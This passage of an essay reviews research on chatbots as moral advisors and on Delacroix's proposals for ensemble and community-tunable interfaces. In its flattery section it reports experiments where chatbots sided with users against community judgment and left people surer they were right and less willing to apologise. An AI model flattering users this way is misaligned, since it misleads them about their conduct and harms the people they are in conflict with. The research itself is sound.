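There is better evidence that models draw on a narrow range of moral views. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset pairs these with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with a written reason. They put each dilemma to ten LLMs as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of human and LLM judgments that found the behaviour acceptable.

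The models' verdicts were close to people's where people agreed. Where opinion was evenly split, even a panel of several models was off by about 30 percentage points, often because the models kept giving the same verdict. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. When the researchers sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and care, the ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions.

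These numbers make the contrast look slightly larger than it is. Within a single dilemma, normalised entropy, a standard measure of variety that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, a real but smaller gap. The comparison is also between one model and a crowd, and any one of Maya's friends would show less variety than a crowd too. The dilemmas come from one English-language forum, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote them before the test. Prompting models with mixtures of values that people tend to invoke on each topic partly corrected the narrowness, cutting the average gap in verdicts from 22 to 8 percentage points.

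*Who Gets the Kidney?* shows a similar loss of variety in a more artificial setting. People and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 such choices, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. For eight models, which each made the choices 60 times, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. The models also rarely expressed indecision, and replacing the option to flip a coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference to most of them.

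The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. These models learned to express indecision but were poor at predicting when people would be undecided. More than 60 per cent of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to express indecision in over three quarters of the cases where the person had not.

None of this shows that users' views have narrowed. People can ignore a chatbot's answer, argue with it or discuss it with someone who disagrees, and they bring different situations to it. Rahman and colleagues compared messages on a scale where 1 means that two texts match closely in meaning. One model's replies to different people scored 0.88 to 0.90, while the people's own messages scored about 0.49 to 0.56. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation when they wrote their advice, but the researchers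 detected no convergence in the advice.

### Flattery and the spread of opinion

If chatbots tell people what they want to hear, two people on opposite sides of a quarrel should come away further apart, which would count against Delacroix's standardisation claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, provide the strongest evidence that flattery affects moral conflicts. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, choosing posts where the community had ruled against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

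They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a flattering chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that didn't flatter. People in the flattering group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better and were keener to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 people.

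One exploratory finding was that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. If the manager described the joke to it, its answer might hardly mention Tomasz. This is close to what Delacroix means by a failure of other-responsiveness, and it can happen without any loss of variety across users. But the experiment measured intentions and compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people ended up more self-righteous than they would have been after talking to a friend.

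It also did not measure whether people's views moved apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested the prediction that a flattering model pushes people further in the direction they already lean, and found instead that conversations with a measurably sycophantic model made decisions less extreme. Flattery may make people surer that they behaved well in a quarrel without making their decisions more extreme in general.

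The most direct test of convergence again comes from Rahman and colleagues, who compared each person's ranking of values with the group average. The rankings did not detectably converge, even though all three models had moved people in much the same direction. By the last task, people who had talked to an LLM differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but not in which values they favoured. With 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate convergence.

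*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a much larger experiment on policy opinions, had a similar result. In it, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. Among those who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on an 11-point scale, though not significantly more than in the travel group. In earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another, it fell by 0.13. Convergence is therefore not always harmful, since good conversation between people can also produce it.

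The data from Lyu and colleagues fit this too. The standard deviations in the table showed no lasting decrease, and they grew among people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, even though that group as a whole had moved towards utilitarianism. Convergence is easier to find in writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Indian participants who wrote with an LLM about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans.

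So far, there is better evidence that language models push people's views in the same direction than that they make those views less varied. But most of these experiments lasted for one conversation, so they are a poor test of a claim about slow change.

### What a long-term study would need

People can change their answer to a moral question without changing how they act. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed decisions about generosity with an LLM or another person. They preferred the LLM's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when the decision had real consequences. Changed answers on a questionnaire are even weaker evidence of changed perception, because a questionnaire presents the moral question, whereas Maya's difficulty was noticing that there was one.

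A study could address the gap by recruiting a few thousand people who seldom discuss personal matters with chatbots, and randomly assigning each of them one of four ways to think through everyday conflicts for a year. One group would use an ordinary chatbot, and another a chatbot that mostly asks questions. People in the third group would each talk to the same volunteer every time, which would test Delacroix's analogy between LLMs and human partners. The last group would keep a private diary, to separate the effect of conversation from that of reflection.

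Every three months, all participants would watch a new short film of a meeting or family dinner in which someone is quietly left out, and describe what happened. The researchers would not mention morality. Coders who didn't know which group each participant was in would record whether each description included the overlooked person, and how early. They would score vocabulary separately. The researchers could also test conduct by putting some participants through a virtual-reality scene like the one Delacroix's team built for doctors. They would measure everyone again after a month without the chatbot, because a habit should outlast the conversations that formed it.

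Researchers would measure convergence separately, by comparing how much people within each group differ in what they notice at the start and at the end. The sample has to be so large because detecting a change in spread takes more people than detecting a change in an average. Some diary-keepers would use chatbots anyway, and companies would update the models halfway through, so the researchers would have to log people's actual chatbot use and which models they talked to. If the ordinary chatbot's users still noticed the person left out as often as the other groups did, and their descriptions stayed as varied, Delacroix's worry would be much harder to defend.

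## What kind of interface does Delacroix propose, and has it been tested?

Delacroix wants some chatbots designed so that users keep thinking after they get an answer and have a say in how the chatbot expresses doubt. She doesn't want people to stop talking to LLMs about moral matters. Nobody has yet tested the full design on human users. The closest thing to a test is a June 2026 simulation in which LLMs played the users.

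### Between a private feeling and a public claim

Delacroix proposes what she calls a transitional conversational space, a setting between private intuition and public debate where people can try out half-formed moral thoughts. She argues that religious communities, civic associations and trade unions used to provide such settings. As they decline, people go straight from private intuition to a public argument in which they have to sound sure of themselves.

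The word "transitional" comes from Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst who wrote about the blanket or soft toy that a small child can't sleep without. The child treats it as neither part of itself nor quite an ordinary object, and sensible parents don't make the child decide which it is. Winnicott thought this helped children get used to a world they don't control, and that play and culture later occupy the same in-between area. Maya's first attempt to describe her unease about the joke was similarly somewhere between a feeling and an accusation, and her friend didn't make her say which it was.

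The analogy also suggests judging a chatbot by whether its users outgrow it, as children gradually lose interest in the blanket. A chatbot might fail that test, because the company that sells it would rather its customers kept coming back. Delacroix says someone would have to monitor whether these interfaces build people's abilities or undermine them, but she doesn't say how.

Delacroix limits the proposal to some LLM interfaces, since many others can reasonably aim for speed or accuracy. She means it to support face-to-face meetings, not replace them. There is some precedent for technology that makes people more receptive to one another. According to van Grunsven, communication devices for non-speaking autistic people have helped others recognise them as people with rich mental lives. But those devices convey the overlooked person's own words, whereas a chatbot that discusses Tomasz with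 Maya has no input from him.

Someone might object that people could talk to a colleague instead of a chatbot. In *The art of AI conversation*, Delacroix answers with the case of a British GP she calls Emily, who worried that she had been defensive on the phone with an angry patient. Emily's colleagues were overloaded, so she talked it through with ChatGPT and came away better able to say what had gone wrong and more confident about what to do next. Realistically, she would otherwise have talked to no one, at least that day. Her case answers the objection well, but she used an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show that anyone needs a special one. Her added confidence is also hard to interpret, because people in the flattery experiments became surer of themselves too.

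### Several answers side by side

The main feature of Delacroix's design is an ensemble interface, which would show users the differing answers of several models side by side instead of combining them into one. In machine learning, an ensemble usually combines the outputs of models trained on different samples of data, by voting or averaging, so that some of their errors cancel out. For Delacroix's interface, developers would train the models on different data, perhaps chosen to reflect different values or the perspectives of different groups.

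Suppose Maya describes the meeting to three such models and gets a different question from each: whether the jokes form a pattern, from the one trained largely on employment cases; whether Tomasz has begun to speak less, from the one trained on migrants' memoirs; and whom else the manager teases, from the one trained on writing about humour at work. A merged answer might well leave out the question about Tomasz, which is the one Maya most needs.

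Delacroix (2022) proposed the idea in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, ten months before ChatGPT was released. She asked why a system that people can interpret today should still be interpretable in five or ten years. Society may change so much that what the system learned no longer holds, and its users may lose the habit of challenging it. Practices such as law depend on people continuing to argue about conflicting values, so she called for "ensemble contestability", features that would let people contest a system's outputs now and in five years' time. In a system that combines several models, designers would leave out the step that resolves the models' differences and document what led each model to its result. In her keynote *Ensemble Contestability*, she presented this as part of a wider project to stop habits from becoming rigid, because seeing the models disagree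 would give people a regular occasion to reconsider.

There is indirect evidence for this. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that a single fluent, authoritative answer can reduce scrutiny and anchor users on the first thing they read. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on an LLM's answers when these were inconsistent. However, they may just have concluded that the model was bad, without thinking harder about the question.

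Showing several answers could also confuse people, or suggest that all the views on the screen are equally good. Maya's manager could read the three answers, pick the most comfortable one and stop there. Delacroix's partial reply is that the interface should show which values and training data shaped each answer, so that users treat it as an interpretation rather than a verdict. That would make each answer seem less authoritative, but someone would still have to decide which answers to include. Whether to include a model that defends ethnic jokes, for example, is a moral decision.

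The opposite danger is that the models agree too much. Russo and colleagues found that even a panel of several models was far from matching human opinion where people were evenly split, so several of today's popular chatbots might show Maya a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Prompting can create more variety, with some effort. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which students discuss ethics in groups with LLM agents. Its designers found that telling a model to take a deontological perspective often produced vague answers. They had to write whole characters, with an age, a degree subject, a writing style and ranked values, and they repeatedly asked test participants whether the characters seemed distinct. The designers choose this kind of variety, and Delacroix doesn't want to leave such choices to designers alone.

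### Who decides how a machine expresses doubt?

An LLM can express moral doubt by hedging, by offering several perspectives or by naming the values in conflict. Delacroix thinks no designer can work out in advance which is best, because that differs between communities and changes with their norms. She therefore proposes tinkerability, the ability of a community of users to experiment with and revise how a system behaves. In a piece for King's College London, she explains that this goes beyond preference settings and lets the community change how the system communicates uncertainty and which information it puts first. A GP comparing diagnostic tools mainly needs a warning that the answer may be incomplete. Emily, going over a difficult call, needed what Delacroix calls humility markers, expressions of doubt that invite the other person to reflect.

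Some tinkering would be technically easy, because a group of users could edit a model's written instructions themselves. The instruction that Cooper and Velásquez used to draw out models' doubts also made them list everyone with a stake in the outcome. It cut the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned at most one affected party from as much as 31 per cent to under 1 per cent. This result covers only what models write and doesn't show that readers become more attentive to people like Tomasz. Delacroix also wants communities to retrain systems through repeated feedback, which is much harder.

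Delacroix considers the simpler option of letting each user adjust their own chatbot insufficient, because she doesn't regard how a chatbot expresses ethical doubt as a matter of personal taste. When a profession decides how its tools should voice doubt, it also negotiates which doubts are legitimate and which decisions need human judgment. Her theory of habit suggests another reason. If a chatbot's questions about Tomasz annoy Maya's manager, the manager can switch them off, and Tomasz has no access to the settings.

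Groups have blind spots too. If everyone who laughed in that meeting voted on the settings, the questions might disappear just as quickly. Delacroix says any such scheme must settle who gets to take part, but she proposes no general rule.

### Revising a prompt for doctors

*Beyond Quantification* gives the most concrete picture of the design, in its example of the doctor whose patient's vague complaints may point to domestic abuse. An ordinary diagnostic assistant might list irritable bowel syndrome at 40 per cent, migraine at 25 and anaemia at 10 (invented figures). Each number may be accurate and give the doctor a reason to order another test, but nothing on the list would lead the doctor to wonder what is happening at the patient's home.

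Delacroix suggests a message saying that the visits warrant "attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and that more time for the patient's own account might help. It contains no diagnosis or probability. The doctor still has to decide what to ask and record, and a note in the file could protect the patient or put them in danger. Delacroix observes that a GP who sees that recording the suspicion raises a question "has already done crucial perceptual work". The message has to help earlier, when the doctor may see only a series of stomach aches, and nobody has tested whether it does.

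Physicians, ethicists and patient advocates would then revise the message's wording and the conditions that trigger it. Suppose the first version appears after four unexplained visits in six months. Doctors report that they have started dismissing it because it keeps appearing for patients whose illnesses are slow to diagnose, so the group narrows the trigger. A patient advocate points out that a violent partner in the consulting room could read the words "family dynamics" on the screen. The group decides to show the message before the patient comes in. An ethicist asks whether it appears more often for poor families, and the group starts to check. Through these discussions, the members also learn what they should be looking for, which matters to Delacroix as much as the improved message.

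The system still uses a numerical threshold of four visits in six months. A good estimate of the risk of abuse might even make the trigger more accurate. The example is more compatible with quantification than the paper's title suggests, because the system can use a calculation to determine when to raise a question without using it to supply the answer.

All this takes time, and organisations usually buy AI to save time. The paper concedes this but argues that in medicine, education and the courts, time spent on these discussions is "essential infrastructure" for keeping the practice alive. That may be right, but Emily turned to ChatGPT because her colleagues had no time to talk, and equally busy doctors would have to do the revising. A small group could revise for thousands of doctors, but then most doctors would receive a finished message and miss the discussion that was supposed to educate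 them.

### A simulation without people

*Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Delacroix co-wrote, tests a smaller part of the proposal. It examines how an artificial moral advisor, an AI system that helps people think through moral questions, could keep a conversation open. One LLM played the advisor and another played the user, who discussed an ethical dilemma with the advisor and filled in questionnaires before and after.

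The advisor used one of three uncertainty strategies or one of three controls. The perspective-multiplying strategy adds viewpoints, so the advisor might raise how the joke sounded to Tomasz when talking with Maya. The tension-preserving strategy keeps a conflict in view without resolving it, such as the one between getting on with the team and being fair to a newcomer. The process-reflecting strategy directs attention to how the user is thinking, so the advisor might ask Maya why she first said only that the joke wasn't very funny. The controls were a baseline advisor, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. The team also described the simulated users in two formats, a declarative one that states a persona's characteristics and a narrative one that conveys them through a story.

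The first finding is that no single model was best at playing the user. Where people are divided over a dilemma, open models (whose weights anyone can download) reproduced the division with personas that took different sides, while closed models did so with personas that each hedged. Even if the averages match, an advisor that encourages doubt would presumably affect five people firmly in favour and five firmly against differently from ten people who can't decide.

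Second, declarative personas better captured the variety of people's initial positions, while narrative personas changed their minds more realistically. Researchers who need both will have to compromise. Third, all six strategies produced distinguishable conversations, so developers can build these differences into an advisor.

The fourth finding matters most for Delacroix's argument. The uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much they led simulated users to revise their positions. This fits her aim, which is to keep people exploring whether or not they switch sides. But this result is also the least likely to carry over to people. An LLM playing a user doesn't get tired or irritated, and it can't leave the conversation. It also has no moral habits for the conversation to change, so even excellent engagement wouldn't show whether a person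 would notice more the next day.

In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix objects that developers increasingly replace human participants with simulated ones, which she thinks "fundamentally misconstrues the nature of democratic participation". The simulation doesn't quite contradict her objection, because it compares styles of conversation and isn't meant to consult a community. It is a reasonable way to discard bad designs before taking up people's time, but a design that does well still needs a trial with people.

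### Advisors that inspire and opponents that argue

Other researchers also want to keep the user thinking, but by different means. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, start from two ways of letting someone know that it is raining. You can tell them, and they take your word for it, or you can point at the window so that they see for themselves. The three researchers want artificial moral advisors to take the second approach. An "authority machine" tells you to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, whereas an "inspiration machine" asks why you might order it.

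Their main reason is that understanding carries over to new cases. Someone who has only been told not to steal from a friend may be lost when a slightly different case comes up. Relying on advice could also erode moral skills, much as relying on satellite navigation can weaken people's sense of direction. They favour a Socratic advisor, which mostly asks questions, but they recognise that asking questions isn't enough. A question such as "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order, and a statement can prompt thought if the user treats it as something to examine. The user's attitude is what matters, and the advisor has to seem worth listening to without seeming to be an authority.

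That balance may be very hard to strike. In the later experiments on deference, Landes, Francis and Everett found that a bare recommendation shifted people's answers about as much as good reasons did. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots shifted people's priorities even when instructed not to recommend anything. Questions can also steer people by directing what they think about next.

Delacroix would agree with much of this, but she wants to change more. The Socratic advisor helps individuals become better moral agents, but experts decide how it is designed. It would be much easier to build and test than her proposal, since it needs only one model and no committee.

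CONSIDER is further along and has a working prototype. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built for disputes that many people now avoid discussing, such as abortion, immigration and war. Users choose a topic and narrow it to a concrete question. They then answer questions about what they believe, why, and how strongly, and confirm a summary. A separate AI agent writes a profile of someone who holds the opposing view, and another argues from that profile. Finally, the system analyses the conversation, including how much humility the user showed. Writing the profile in advance is clever, because an opponent improvised during the conversation might drift towards the user's own words and assumptions.

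The aim is to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take this aim from John Stuart Mill, who argued that a belief nobody challenges becomes "dead dogma", held out of habit. Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, makes a related case for LLMs as "low-risk epistemic spaces", where people can test arguments without the social consequences of a quarrel.

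CONSIDER suits people who already have a position. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years would probably find a well-prepared opponent more useful than another invitation to explore. Maya had only a vague discomfort, so a system that began by asking for her core belief and how strongly she held it would risk the premature formalisation Delacroix warns about.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and their seminar produced a list of risks, but nobody has yet evaluated its effects on users. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that people may come to prefer the machine to human opponents, or hold their views more firmly when it challenges them. They also worry that the system could look pluralistic while drawing on a narrow range of moral views. That risk is especially clear because CONSIDER uses models from one family, Llama 3, for every role. Delacroix's plan to train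 models on different data is a more serious attempt to avoid this risk, but it is much more expensive.

### Would people use it?

All these designs are more demanding to use than an ordinary chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI but took effort to use. Companies have little reason to require that effort, particularly since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

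Delacroix argues that professions should act soon, because she expects commercial incentives to determine the design of these tools before regulation arrives. She criticises professionals for waiting for rules to protect them. As evidence that there are other ways to build technology, she cites Masakhane, a grassroots project on machine translation for African languages, whose participants voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. Masakhane shows that a community can build language technology for itself, but not that people will choose a tool that makes them work harder.

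Her proposal therefore has better prospects in hospitals, schools and courts, where an institution chooses the software and can require its staff to use it, than with people at home, who can switch to a different app, as Maya could after her bad meeting.
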